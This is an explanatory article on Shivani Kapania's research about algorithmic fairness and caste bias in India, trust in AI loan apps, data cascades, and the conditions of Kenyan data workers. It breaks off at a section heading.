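# Shivani Kapania's research on AI trust, fairness and data work in India and Kenya

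## Kapania's work and the case for studying AI harms in India

Shivani Kapania is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use and understand computer systems and how those systems affect them. Kapania's research relies mostly on interviews, with people ranging from AI engineers to sanitation workers in south India. It is part of responsible AI, the research and company practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe for the people they affect. Nearly all of Kapania's work is co-authored, and other people led several of the papers.

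Kapania earned a computer science degree in Delhi and held a research post on phone apps for people with low literacy. In May 2020 Kapania joined Google Research in Bangalore as a pre-doctoral researcher and stayed three years. After a two-month fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Kapania began a PhD in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in August 2023, the latest post on Kapania's CV.

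According to a Weizenbaum Institute profile, Kapania's research has two goals. One is to understand how people make datasets for machine learning. This is called data work, and it involves collecting, labelling, checking and moderating the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. (An annotator is a data worker who attaches the labels or ratings.) The other goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. Both goals raise the question of whose knowledge and labour go into an AI system, and what say those people, and the people it is used to judge, have over it.

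The computer-science bibliography dblp lists these main papers:

- 2021: *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, led by Nithya Sambasivan, on data cascades, chains of later failures that begin with a neglected problem in the data. It won a best paper award at CHI, a leading HCI conference.
- 2022: *"Because AI is 100% right and safe"*, led by Kapania, on why people in India accept what AI systems tell them. In the same year Meena, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2022), in *Inheriting Discrimination*, with Kapania as third author, described how data systems treat sanitation and domestic workers.
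- 2023: *A hunt for the Snark*, led by Kapania, on annotator diversity, and *Designing Responsible AI*, led by Qiaosi Wang, on user-experience designers.
- 2024: *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, led by Michael Madaio, on how practitioners pick up the field.
- 2025: three papers led by Kapania, on synthetic data (data generated by a model instead of being collected from people or the world), on language models as stand-ins for interview participants, and on HCI researchers' own use of language models. Kapania also co-wrote a study of expertise in content moderation, led by Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir.

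Kapania has also worked on the conditions of data workers in Kenya.

### Why fairness tests built for the United States can fail in India

Kapania's India studies start from *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, a paper she did not co-write. In it, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argued that the usual ways of checking an algorithm for bias depend on Western, largely American, conditions, and that using them unchanged in India could do little for people there or even harm them. All five authors worked at Google Research, where Sambasivan was one of Kapania's advisers. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them in India and nine in the United States, and read news reports and policy documents about algorithms deployed in India.

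A typical fairness test compares outcomes between groups of people. One common standard, equal opportunity, looks only at people who merit the good outcome. It requires, for example, that a lender approve the same share of women as of men among borrowers who would repay. To run such a test, an auditor needs records with one row per person and a way to tell which group each person belongs to. The auditor also needs an agreed idea of what counts as unfair, and somebody with the power to act on a bad result. Facial recognition in the United States came close to meeting all these conditions. Researchers had well-studied categories and access to data and models, companies responded to reports of bias, journalists kept up the pressure, and bans and moratoria followed.

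The records are the first thing to give way in India. About half the population had no internet access at the time, and those left out were mainly women, rural people and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. People who did appear in the data could appear wrongly. Women often borrowed phones, so one number could stand for several people. In door-to-door surveys the male head of a household sometimes answered for the women, and the survey recorded the answers as theirs. Interviewees also worried about apps that map unsafe areas for women. Middle-class users supply most of the reports, and they tend to mark Muslim, slum and Dalit neighbourhoods as dangerous, which could bring heavier policing there. (Dalits are the people whom the caste order places at the very bottom and whom others once called "untouchable".)

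Most fairness research measures race and gender, but an auditor in India would also need to consider religion, class and caste, a ranked identity that people inherit at birth. Datasets may have no caste column, yet a surname, occupation or neighbourhood can reveal caste. The proxies used for race in America work less well in India. US postcodes are fairly uniform because of past segregation, while an Indian postcode can contain both a slum and expensive houses. Skin tone is less closely linked to group in India than it is to race in America. Names reveal a great deal, but India has no large public file of names like the one from the US census.

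Ideas of fairness differ too. The fairness criterion called equal opportunity takes its name and much of its logic from American law. India's constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups, and nearly all the interviewees cited them as a basis for algorithmic fairness. Meeting a quota is a different mathematical problem from equalising approval rates. University admissions in India match students' ranked preferences to places across hundreds of programmes while filling several quotas at once, a problem fairness researchers had barely studied.

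The final issue is recourse, a way to get a wrong decision corrected. Interviewees described complaint channels as absent or demeaning. Automation also removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to sort out problems in person. One researcher pointed out that if a central server stops someone's welfare payment, the community does not know what went wrong or whom to ask.

These failures combine in lending apps. Many Indians have no credit history, so the apps score them using data from their phones. Popular apps counted it in a borrower's favour if they called their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts and played car-racing games. A woman who shares her husband's phone leaves little of this data, even though women repay at high rates, according to microfinance studies. One interviewee had found women getting round this by borrowing and repaying in the names of male relatives.

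In an invented example, an auditor applies an equal-opportunity test to the app. Of 100 women who would repay, 40 apply in their own names and the app approves 30. The other 60 apply through husbands and brothers. Together with 100 men who would also repay, they bring the applications in men's names to 160, of which the app approves 120. The auditor finds a 75% approval rate for each sex and passes the app. But the audit has counted 60 women as men, and their repayments will count in favour of men when the developer trains the next version. The auditor cannot check for caste bias because nobody recorded caste. The ten women the app rejected may have no one to ask for an explanation.

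Sambasivan and colleagues concluded that adjusting models for Indian groups would be window dressing if nothing else changed. Their account of what can go wrong is persuasive, but they didn't measure how often it does. They tested no models, and most of their evidence comes from experts describing other people's lives. They also grant that their concerns may hold in other countries. Shared phones and useless complaint lines exist in America too, so much of the difference between the two countries is one of degree. Caste and reservations are what an American toolkit most clearly lacks.

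### Sanitation and domestic workers

Between January and June 2021, Meena and colleagues interviewed 14 sanitation workers, 11 domestic workers and 7 community leaders in Bangalore and Madurai, by phone because of the pandemic. Most sanitation and domestic workers come from the Scheduled Castes, the legal category that covers Dalits, and their supervisors and employers usually come from castes ranked above them. Supervisors tracked the workers with fingerprint readers, face recognition, cameras and WhatsApp photos, and lenders scored them with credit-risk tools. Meena and colleagues argue that these systems inherit three properties of the institutions that install them.

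Workers had to spend their own time and money to record their attendance because of where the fingerprint reader was placed. A single reader served three city wards, so most participants travelled two or three kilometres a day to use it. Some spent 40 rupees on the trip, about 8% of a day's income. Those without the fare could borrow 50 to 100 rupees from a moneylender at 10% interest a day, and a few stayed away from work when money ran short. During the pandemic, employers introduced attendance by mobile phone to avoid contact, and this saved workers both time and money.

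Another is a preference for whatever is easy to count, which the paper calls "valourised mathematization". Work was measured by hours present, even for people who clean drains and come out struggling to breathe. A face-detection system for attendance failed on faces swollen by workplace injuries. After protests, supervisors let workers sign a paper register when the camera failed, and some workers then used both the camera and the register every day to be safe. Credit tools had a similar problem. Workers borrow from microfinance lenders in groups of ten to twenty. When one group could not repay, the lender barred every member from future loans, although all of them had kept up their contributions.

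The remaining property is one-way transparency. Workers had to send photographs of finished tasks, but they received no payslips and did not know how supervisors allocated jobs. A community leader described the gravest case. A camera outside an officer's house had recorded a sanitation worker on a holiday, and jewels had gone missing from the house. Police beat the man over several days and threatened his family, and he killed himself. Meena and colleagues note that the camera was not biased. The footage made a powerful accuser's claim look like technical proof, a harm that no test of the camera's accuracy would detect.

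The participants objected to who controlled the records, not to technology as such. Some wanted wages paid automatically into their bank accounts to stop superiors from stealing them, and one domestic worker wanted an automatic log of her extra hours and pay.

The team recruited a small sample through NGOs, community members and the first author's own contacts. None of the authors has lived as a Dalit, and they warn that they may have missed things as a result. The study has no comparison group of higher-caste workers in similar jobs, so it cannot separate the effect of caste from that of poverty or of work without a contract. The evidence gives good support to the claim that old hierarchies persist inside the new systems. The stronger claim, that the systems make oppression worse, is best supported where they add a clearly new cost, such as the fare to the fingerprint reader.

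### Caste bias in current models

In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues wrote that hardly anyone examined AI in India for bias. That has changed, at least for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An MIT Technology Review investigation, excerpted by The Living Library, found widespread caste bias in OpenAI's products, including GPT-5. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". Sentence completion is a crude test of bias, since the answer may reflect who actually does the job. Three larger studies from 2026 go further.

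*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with short stories about two people and questions that the stories did not settle, so the right answer was "unknown". Some versions named each person's group. Others only hinted at it, for instance by saying that someone wears a *janeu*, a thread associated with Brahmins, the highest-ranked caste. A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means the stereotyped answer every time. Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.05 when the group was named and 0.31 when it was only hinted at. They scored 0.60 on hints of caste, the highest of six dimensions. Fairness instructions with five worked examples cut the overall average to 0.06 but left caste at 0.23. Commercial models did better. Without those instructions and examples, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite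 scored 0.15.

The caste cues relied on only ten Indian annotators, and most of the open models were small or already dated. Still, this is good evidence that fixes that work for other groups can fail for caste. It also qualifies the 2021 argument, because Vedula and colleagues adapted a Western benchmark and the method worked well enough once people in India had checked the cues.

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for salary, pay-rise and pricing advice in the Indian technology sector, changing only one stated identity at a time across 39,150 prompts. They measured the gap between two answers as the difference divided by their average, so 900,000 rupees against 1.1 million is a gap of 20%. The average gap over all identities was 20.2%. For caste, in English, it ranged from about 8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38% for Sarvam 105B. Sarvam is developed in India,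 so local development does not guarantee a smaller gap.

These gaps do not consistently disadvantage Dalits. Nair and colleagues measured whether a model ranked the castes in the same order from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For caste in English, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. Rewording the question also changed the order, almost completely for Sarvam. Much of the gap therefore looks like instability triggered by mentioning caste, which still makes the answers a poor basis for salary advice. Disability and village location had more consistent effects. Several models gave lower figures to people with an intellectual disability, and often suggested lower prices for customers in villages than for those in big cities.

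The clearest example of models ranking people by caste comes from matchmaking. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) took real profiles from a matrimonial website, varied caste and income, and had five families of models rate the matches. Same-caste matches scored up to about 30% higher than matches across castes. Ratings fell with distance in the caste hierarchy, with an extra penalty for Dalit candidates. But the researchers had told each model to judge as a bride or groom of a given caste, on points such as social acceptance. A 2012 survey put marriages between castes in India at about 5%, so a model that merely predicted families' reactions would produce much the same ranking. The harm depends on whether a matchmaking service uses that prediction as a recommendation.

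All of these tests begin with a typed prompt. Most of the people Meena and colleagues interviewed owned only a basic phone, and they were harmed by systems that other people operated. Better scores on caste benchmarks would not solve problems such as the distance to the fingerprint reader.

### How far "Global South" describes this work

Researchers often classify studies like these as work on the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The label only partly fits Kapania's work, because several of the papers, among them those on company practitioners and HCI researchers, include or centre on people in the United States.

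Conditions also vary within India. One computer scientist told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a village its owner is "the richest in town", so a credit model that treated motorbikes as a sign of wealth would not work in both places. A model's bias can vary by language too. *AmchiBias* (2026) measures stereotypes about groups in the state of Goa, on a scale where 50% means no lean either way. In English, all five models leaned towards caste stereotypes, scoring between 53.5% and 67.3%. In Konkani, a language of Goa, three of them scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. One possible reason is that Konkani speakers have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin, which differ from those used in the rest of India.

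## How AI gains authority over its users in India

In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) studied attitudes to AI in India, where many people see it as something to aspire to. Most of the people they surveyed were willing to accept an AI system's decisions. The team argued that this showed AI authority, which is a power to influence people's actions that those people accept as legitimate without adequate evidence of what the system can do. An AI system can get the same deference that patients give a doctor without anything comparable to the doctor's exams and licence.

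The team interviewed 32 people in India about four hypothetical scenarios in which an AI system makes a decision. They then ran an online survey of 459 people who had heard of AI. They used the interviews to explain why people accepted AI decisions and the survey to estimate roughly how common acceptance was.

### How a loan app gains authority

In this account, people trust AI because of four things outside the system itself: bad experiences with institutions, optimistic stories about AI, earlier technologies that worked, and a lack of alternatives. Together these give AI authority, which shows in people's faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude towards it. People with these attitudes tend not to challenge the system when it gets something wrong.

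One of the scenarios was a loan application decided by AI. Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied real cases in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*. They interviewed 29 people on low and middle incomes, mostly in the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used instant-loan apps. These apps use machine learning to lend small sums within minutes. Sambasivan is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent, but the second shows how the chain works with real loans.

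In lending, AI's authority begins with how banks treat borrowers. Bank staff asked for birth certificates, caste certificates and guarantors that many borrowers did not have, and one borrower said staff told them the server was down and to come back the next day. Moneylenders were quicker but harsher. One charged a borrower 500 rupees in interest on a one-month loan of 2,000 rupees and harassed the borrower for the money. An app later gave the same person three months to repay a loan and charged 300 rupees. Asking relatives for help could also be humiliating. When one mother asked hers for help with school fees, they told her to move the child to a free government school.

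Optimistic stories about AI add to the appeal of lending apps. The Indian state promotes AI as a way out of poverty and cites financial technology as one of its successes. Someone whose phone gives reliable directions may also expect a lending app to work just as well, although predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan is much harder than finding a route. A borrower whom the bank and the family have both turned away may have no other way to get a loan.

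One borrower had faith in a loan app without being able to inspect how it worked, saying, "It does not see caste or religion or skin color." Another thought it would be wrong to lend women less than men, but was confident that the apps did not mean to discriminate. This borrower came close to forgiving the apps, judging them by their supposed intentions rather than their results. When an app rejected borrowers without giving a reason, they often felt ashamed and were less likely to tell friends or look for help. Gratitude was widespread, and several participants were delighted to take part because they hoped the researchers' report would pass on their thanks to the loan companies.

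Loan apps often deducted 20 to 25% of a loan in fees, so someone who borrowed 10,000 rupees might receive 8,000 and still owe 10,000, plus any interest. Some lenders also pressured late payers through people in their phone contacts. One borrower lost friends and a job after a lender circulated a photo and details of the debt. Even so, very few participants criticised the platforms.

But these borrowers were less trusting than the chain implies, and they dealt privately with the flaws they suspected. The one who said the app did not see skin colour identified as dark-skinned and also talked about lightening a selfie with an editing app, in case the face check worked badly on dark skin. A woman who guessed that men got higher credit limits borrowed through her husband's phone. Another borrower suspected that the offer of a bigger loan was a trick to get the current one repaid.

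That suggests people also leave errors unchallenged because they need the money. Better information might correct misplaced faith, but it will not do much to help a borrower who already doubts the app and has no other lender. Interviews can't show how much each reason contributes, or whether the four sources cause the acceptance. To find out, researchers would need to compare, for instance, people whose banks had treated them well with people whose banks had not.

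### What 79.2% acceptance means

Kapania and colleagues asked survey respondents how accepting they were of AI decisions in general and in particular situations. These are the shares who were at least "moderately accepting":

| Decision | Share accepting |
|---|---|
| AI decisions in general | 79.2% |
| Choosing a route | 87.3% |
| Assessing a loan | 76.2% |
| Medical diagnosis | 72.8% |
| Hiring | 72.3% |

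The 79.2% figure combines moderate and strong acceptance of AI decisions. Of the 459 respondents, 57.3% were "very" or "extremely" accepting and about 22% were moderately accepting. About 17% were less accepting than that, and 3.5% chose "not at all". It would be equally accurate, though less dramatic, to report that a little over half strongly accepted AI decisions.

Acceptance alone also doesn't show authority, which depends on people lacking good evidence. Acceptance was highest for routes, where users have the best evidence because they soon find out whether the directions were good, so their trust looks sensible. It is more worrying that acceptance was not much lower in the other cases. A job applicant can hardly ever check whether hiring software chose the right person, yet acceptance there was only 15 points lower than for routes.

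The respondents came from an online panel and were mostly young and educated. They said what they would accept in imagined situations, which may differ from what they would do after a real refusal. The survey also excluded the many people who had not heard of AI. According to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*, a later survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that only 46% of Indians had heard or read even a little about AI, compared with a median of 81% across 25 countries. If 79.2% of that 46% accepted AI decisions, they would make up about 36% of the population.

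The survey also can't show that Indians are more accepting of AI than people elsewhere, because the team surveyed no other country. The team warned against comparing scales like this one across cultures, because people tend to rate themselves against those around them. Someone who answers "moderately accepting" among enthusiasts might be more accepting of AI than someone who gives the same answer among sceptics.

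### Is it a mistake to prefer the app?

One objection is that people may be right to prefer AI to the human alternative. Suppose a corrupt loan officer turns down 30 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, because they can't pay a bribe or belong to the wrong caste, while an app turns down 20. An applicant who prefers the app has chosen well, and it would be odd to call that a vulnerability.

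Kapania and colleagues reply that the sources of people's trust are not evidence of the system's quality. Suppose the app got worse and turned down 50 of the 100 instead of 20. The loan officer would be just as corrupt, the news stories just as hopeful and the other options just as few, so people would trust the app as much as before. This means that when the app turned down only 20, their trust was right by luck.

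It goes slightly too far, though. Applicants don't have to bribe software, and someone who knows this knows something relevant about the app. A record of useful technology is also weak evidence in the app's favor. And someone who knows that the officer is corrupt, and knows nothing about the app, has good reason to try the app. But the comparison gives no reason to believe that the app's refusals are correct, or that a refused borrower must be at fault.

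The comparison can also leave out the people behind the app. If a lender trains its model on the officer's past decisions, the model may learn the officer's prejudices. Removing the officer doesn't remove the debt collectors either, as Ramesh and colleagues' interviewees found. Someone could describe themselves as "very accepting" because they reasonably prefer the app to a bad alternative, or because they unreasonably believe the app is right. The interviews give good evidence that some people in India hold the unreasonable belief, but the 79.2% cannot show how common it is.

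### Attitudes since chatbots became common

The 2022 paper came out several months before ChatGPT. Since then many more Indians have used AI tools directly, and surveys still find high trust. In the Indian results of KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study led by University of Melbourne researchers, 76% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 90% accepted or approved of it. The average willingness to trust across 47 countries was 46%, according to *Open* magazine's *In AI India Trusts*. This is the international comparison that the 2022 study lacked, although the warning about scales still applies. Emerging economies in general were more trusting than developed ones, so an explanation specific to India would leave much of the pattern unexplained.

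KPMG also found that 78% of the same respondents were concerned about bad outcomes from AI, and that 54% had experienced or seen some. They may be forgiving AI in the way Kapania and colleagues described, or they may be weighing the bad outcomes against the benefits, which 86% had experienced or seen.

KPMG's workplace figures are more troubling: 81% had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 73% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The figures don't measure how often this happened, and a single unchecked email matters little. But they show that people can learn of a chatbot's errors and still not check its output.

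Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in India online in March and April 2026, mostly from the urban, better-off part of the population, and 63% said they did not always verify AI outputs. A separate India report from Ipsos (2026) also gives a figure of 63%, but describes these people as fully trusting AI "without needing to verify the output". This is a much stronger claim, since someone who checks medical advice but not recipes fits only the first description. It is also hard to reconcile with the India report's conclusion that many users treat AI as an assistant and not as an "infallible authority". The safer reading is that most respondents sometimes don't verify AI outputs.

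About 67% of Ipsos respondents also said they used AI tools even when they did not fully trust them, which complicates the idea of AI authority. Kapania and colleagues describe trust as leading to reliance, but these respondents relied on AI while doubting it, much like the borrowers who suspected the loan apps and used them anyway. Measuring trust alone would therefore not show how much people rely on AI.

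Self-blame has continued into the chatbot period, at least for a minority of users. In *The AI trust index* (2026), a survey of 1,000 working Indians by the software company Zoho, one in four said they would blame themselves if an AI tool gave them wrong medical advice. Some of that blame may be fair if the person could have seen a doctor but asked a chatbot instead, unlike the shame of a borrower who did nothing wrong and was refused a loan.

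Who provides the system also matters. Sengupta et al. tested this in an experiment with 192 students at two elite Indian institutions, 108 studying technology and 84 law. Each student read about the benefits and risks of six uses of AI, including skin-cancer detection, face recognition on the metro and advice on bail. About half, chosen at random, read that the public sector had built or was running the systems, and the rest read the same about the private sector. The students then rated each use from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

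The public version got more support in five of the six cases, all except online content moderation. Students were randomly assigned a version to read, so the difference can be attributed to the provider. In their comments, students worried that private companies would misuse data or put profit first. These results make it harder to explain acceptance of AI by a general faith in it. They also fit poorly with the idea that distrust of institutions drives people towards AI, since these students preferred AI provided by the state.

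Law students were much more sceptical than technology students. On average they rated every use except cancer detection below neutral, and many of their comments raised privacy, free speech and surveillance. Mentioning risks and using a scale that offered a clear way to oppose a system may have helped to bring out this scepticism. The students had volunteered and were mostly urban and privileged, so the results can't represent Indian opinion, but they show that high acceptance is not a fixed national trait.

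BOOM reports that the Pew survey also found that nearly 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country surveyed. If Pew asked every respondent both this question and whether they had heard of AI, at least 43% trusted the government to regulate something they had not reported hearing about. This resembles what Kapania and colleagues meant by authority without evidence, except that the authority here is the government's. Sengupta et al. point out that such attitudes could make it easier to expand state surveillance.

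### Why users cannot be the main check on errors

Kapania and colleagues want developers to aim for calibrated trust, whereas much work on AI products tries to raise trust. In India, developers may sometimes need to lower users' trust, for example by telling loan applicants that the app makes mistakes and explaining how to get a person to review a refusal.

They also want companies to stop treating trust as the measure of success. A grateful borrower who pays high fees and recommends the app to friends looks like a success on a trust survey. A lender would learn more by counting how many refusals a reviewer overturns, or how often people follow wrong advice. More realistic stories about AI would also help, since optimistic ones are one source of its authority, but companies selling apps have little reason to tell them.

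The last proposal concerns audits, which often rely on users being sceptical. The kind of public pressure that changed facial recognition in the United States is less likely to build if users feel indebted to the company or blame themselves for the problems an audit finds. Audits in India therefore need some other way to get those problems corrected.

This seems right, and there is an even stronger argument for it than the one about users' attitudes, because even a perfectly sceptical user often could not detect the error. Each of the 20 good borrowers whom the app refused gets the same message as a person who would never have repaid, and cannot see how the app treated anybody else. The lender doesn't find out either, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay. To discover the mistake, someone would have to lend to a sample of the people the app rejects and see how many repay.

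Bias in chatbots is hidden in a similar way. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate. Yet in tests by Nair and colleagues, models changed their salary advice when a prompt mentioned caste. A user who asks only once won't see the answer that someone of another caste would have received. Calibrated trust works better for errors that users can check, such as a wrong date in a report, if they have the time and make the effort.

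Ramesh and colleagues suggest giving borrowers collective spaces to make sense of these systems. Comparing experiences would let them see patterns that no single borrower can. But many had chosen the apps so that nobody would know they were in debt, and some had seen what happened when their contacts found out. A regulator can examine lenders' records without asking borrowers to come forward. India's central bank gave the apps little attention until December 2020, by which time several predatory lenders were flourishing.

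## How data work is undervalued and what follows

Many of the errors that users cannot detect start in the data. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied how such errors arise in projects where mistakes can hurt people, such as cancer detection and credit assessment. They argued that AI developers neglect data because their field rewards them for building models. Kapania's 2026 study in Kenya examined the people who do the data work.

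### How a data cascade builds

Between May and July 2020 the team interviewed 53 AI practitioners by video for about 75 minutes each. Most were engineers or startup founders. Twenty-three of the practitioners worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States, ten in Nigeria, two in Kenya and one each in Ghana and Uganda. Practitioners said that a new model could bring publications and job offers, but hardly anyone noticed an improvement to a dataset. Clients were reluctant to pay for good data. University courses had trained people on small, clean datasets, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

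The team described four types of data cascade. The percentages are the shares of interviewees who reported each one, and some reported several.

| Type of cascade | Share | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the physical world | 54.7% | Developers train a model on clean data and then use it in messy conditions | Specks of dust on images defeat a model that detects eye disease |
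| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Developers make decisions that need a doctor's or a ranger's knowledge | A model learns from an insurer's past decisions, 10 to 15% of them wrong |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | The people collecting the data gain nothing from doing it well | Field staff leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Nobody writes down how or when the data came about | A medical robotics team loses four months of data |

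Developers on a wildlife project in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike and gave the predictions to patrollers, who said the locations were wrong. Working with the patrollers, the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. If the patrols, which were already short of resources, had followed the model, they might have crowded into some areas and left poachers free to work in others.

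Ordinary testing can easily miss a gap like this, because developers usually test a model on a portion of the same data. Suppose poachers strike 100 times, 80 times by a river and 20 times by a road. Rangers mostly use the road, so they record 18 attacks there and only six by the river. A model that always predicts the road will be right about 75% of the recorded attacks and 20% of the real ones. If patrols then follow the model, they will find more attacks by the road, and the next dataset will be even more lopsided.

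A better model trained on those records would have the same problem. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how faithfully the data represent the world, as well as how closely the model fits the data. Developers of wildlife models had to go back and find out where the water was, which land was forest, and whether a person in the data was a villager, a ranger or a poacher. Patrollers could have told them much of this at the start, but developers tended to consult such experts only after a model had gone wrong.

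Pay and recognition affect data quality too. One community health worker in India stopped taking care over data collection because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of quality. In another project, doctors cut tests short, and 25 to 30% of the recordings were under ten minutes and useless for analysis. Front-line staff got extra work from these partnerships, and some made data up, while senior managers got joint publications and media attention.

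High payments for each record sometimes led people to collect too much of one kind of data, so paying more isn't a complete answer. One researcher got better results by showing collectors the quality of their data as they entered it. The team also proposed that conferences require papers to document their datasets, and that employers count data work in promotions. Sambasivan (2021) reports in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* that the study informed new guidelines on data in the PAIR Guidebook, a manual for AI developers and designers.

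### How common are cascades?

The paper's abstract reports a "92% prevalence" of data cascades. This is the share of interviewees who described at least one cascade (49 of 53, including 24 who described two or more), not the share of AI projects that had one. If every interviewee had worked on five projects, and 49 of them had met one cascade each, only 18% of the projects would have been affected.

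The way the team recruited interviewees may also have inflated the count. It found them through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and told people beforehand what the questions would cover, so those with a good story about bad data may have been more likely to agree. But the count could instead be too low, because the worst cascades took two or three years to show up and some interviewees may not have discovered theirs yet.

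Conflicting rewards came up with eight of the 14 people working in Africa but only two of the 16 in the United States. A plausible reason is that the US group could more often use existing sources such as satellite images, while those in Africa had to ask nurses, farmers or patrollers to collect data on top of their jobs. The difference is only suggestive, because with so few people, a handful of different answers would change it.

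Interviews are better at showing how a failure came about, and the study does this convincingly, but it is less convincing on how much of the damage comes from undervaluing data. That explanation fits cascades caused by conflicting rewards closely. It fits the most common type less well, since wind can move a traffic camera however much the developers care about data. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their data throughout, worked closely with experts and kept good records. This supports the claim that cascades are often avoidable, although those teams may also have had more money or easier problems.

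### What "entrapment" means in Kenya

In *"The plan is just survival"* (2026), Kapania and colleagues call the conditions that hold Kenyan data workers in insecure work a "regime of entrapment". This is a stronger claim than that the work pays badly, because badly paid workers aren't trapped if they can leave for something better. Journalists, workers' groups and other researchers have gathered the kinds of evidence needed to judge the claim, on why people take these jobs and what happens when they try to leave.

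People come to data work with high hopes. Technology jobs are central to the Kenyan government's economic strategy, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. *How tech workers can spot deceptive recruitment in Kenya* (Archer, 2026) reports that recruiters attract people from across Africa with advertisements for "AI work", "data annotation" or "administrative support", and that the jobs are not always as advertised. The employer is often an outsourcing company working for a large technology company such as Meta.

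Joan Kinyua, founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, joined the industry because of its pay and promise. In BehanBox's *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery* (2026), she and fellow activist Michael Geoffrey Asia describe monthly contracts, pay of 24,000 shillings or less (under $200) and no medical cover. CloudFactory, an outsourcing company, has introduced three- and six-month contracts, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

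Some workers sell data about themselves as well as their time. In a worker-led study for the Data Workers' Inquiry, based on nine interviews in Kenya, one person described a request for photos of his feet. Another had documented her child's sleep, and a third had sold pictures of his face from different angles for cents.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026) borrows the phrase "regime of entrapment", but its testimonies are not findings of Kapania and colleagues. It gathered them by approaching workers directly and circulating a survey in encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. Several moderators described being "on the bench", meaning that their employer stops paying them but expects them to stay available. Taking another job is hard because they could be called back at any time. One woman, whom the article calls Vivian, waited for a call that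 never came and struggled to pay for rent and food.

Moderators also had to keep up their scores. Software counted how many tasks they completed per hour and how often their decisions differed from a quality check, and the results could affect bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. Moderators had little opportunity to appeal.

Leaving the industry can be difficult even for people with other qualifications. AlgorithmWatch mentions an accounting graduate who had spent eight years in data work. The jobs rarely provide a certificate that another employer would recognise, and some contracts contain non-compete clauses.

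Migrants can also be unable to go home. Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, a Nigerian, worked in Kenya for the outsourcing company Teleperformance. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), published after her death, cites media reports that her superiors laughed and refused when she asked for the ticket home that her contract promised. She had no work permit, and Fairwork writes that management knew this would prevent her from leaving the country.

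These accounts show that entrapment happens, but not how often. AlgorithmWatch doesn't say how many people answered its survey, and workers with a grievance had more reason to reply. Larger surveys have a similar problem. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 67 of the 81 data workers who responded were unemployed at the time, perhaps because former workers felt freer to talk. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reached 134 workers in Kenya through the messaging channel of a workers' collective, which would miss people with no connection to the collective.

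The high unemployment in the 2025 survey also complicates the idea of a trap, because most of the respondents were no longer in the jobs said to trap them. If the trap is real, it keeps people in a cycle of short contracts and unpaid waiting more than in any one job. To test that, researchers would have to track the employment of a group of workers for several years.

### Skilled work with a routine job title

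Kinyua argues in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the technology industry treats data work as entry-level or temporary and uses this to justify poor conditions. That description doesn't fit workers like Edwin Mwaura, one of the Kenyans in WageIndicator's article, who has been labelling data for eight years.

Workers' contracts provide some direct evidence that data work is undervalued. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), researchers helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their records under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data law. Four obtained their contracts. Both contracts from Kenya gave the job title as "customer service representative", which leaves out the work of judging violent or political material.

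The 2025 study by Kapania, Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir and others is about the expertise that moderators of harmful content need. In one of AlgorithmWatch's testimonies, Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, describes having to review posts about the war there, many of which showed what was happening to his own people. The software flagged posts that could have been either hate speech or news reporting, and he had to decide quickly which they were. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the conflict and of how people talk about it. Hard cases slowed him down, which lowered his scores and lost him bonuses.

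A scoring system like this gives moderators a reason to guess. Someone who spends five minutes working out what a post means will complete fewer tasks than someone who picks an answer at once. If a company later trains an automatic filter on those decisions, the guesses become ground truth, the labels treated as correct. That would be a data cascade caused by how the company pays its moderators. Aman's account doesn't show that this happened, but the Indian health worker's account shows that people take less care over data when care earns them nothing.

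### The case for the jobs

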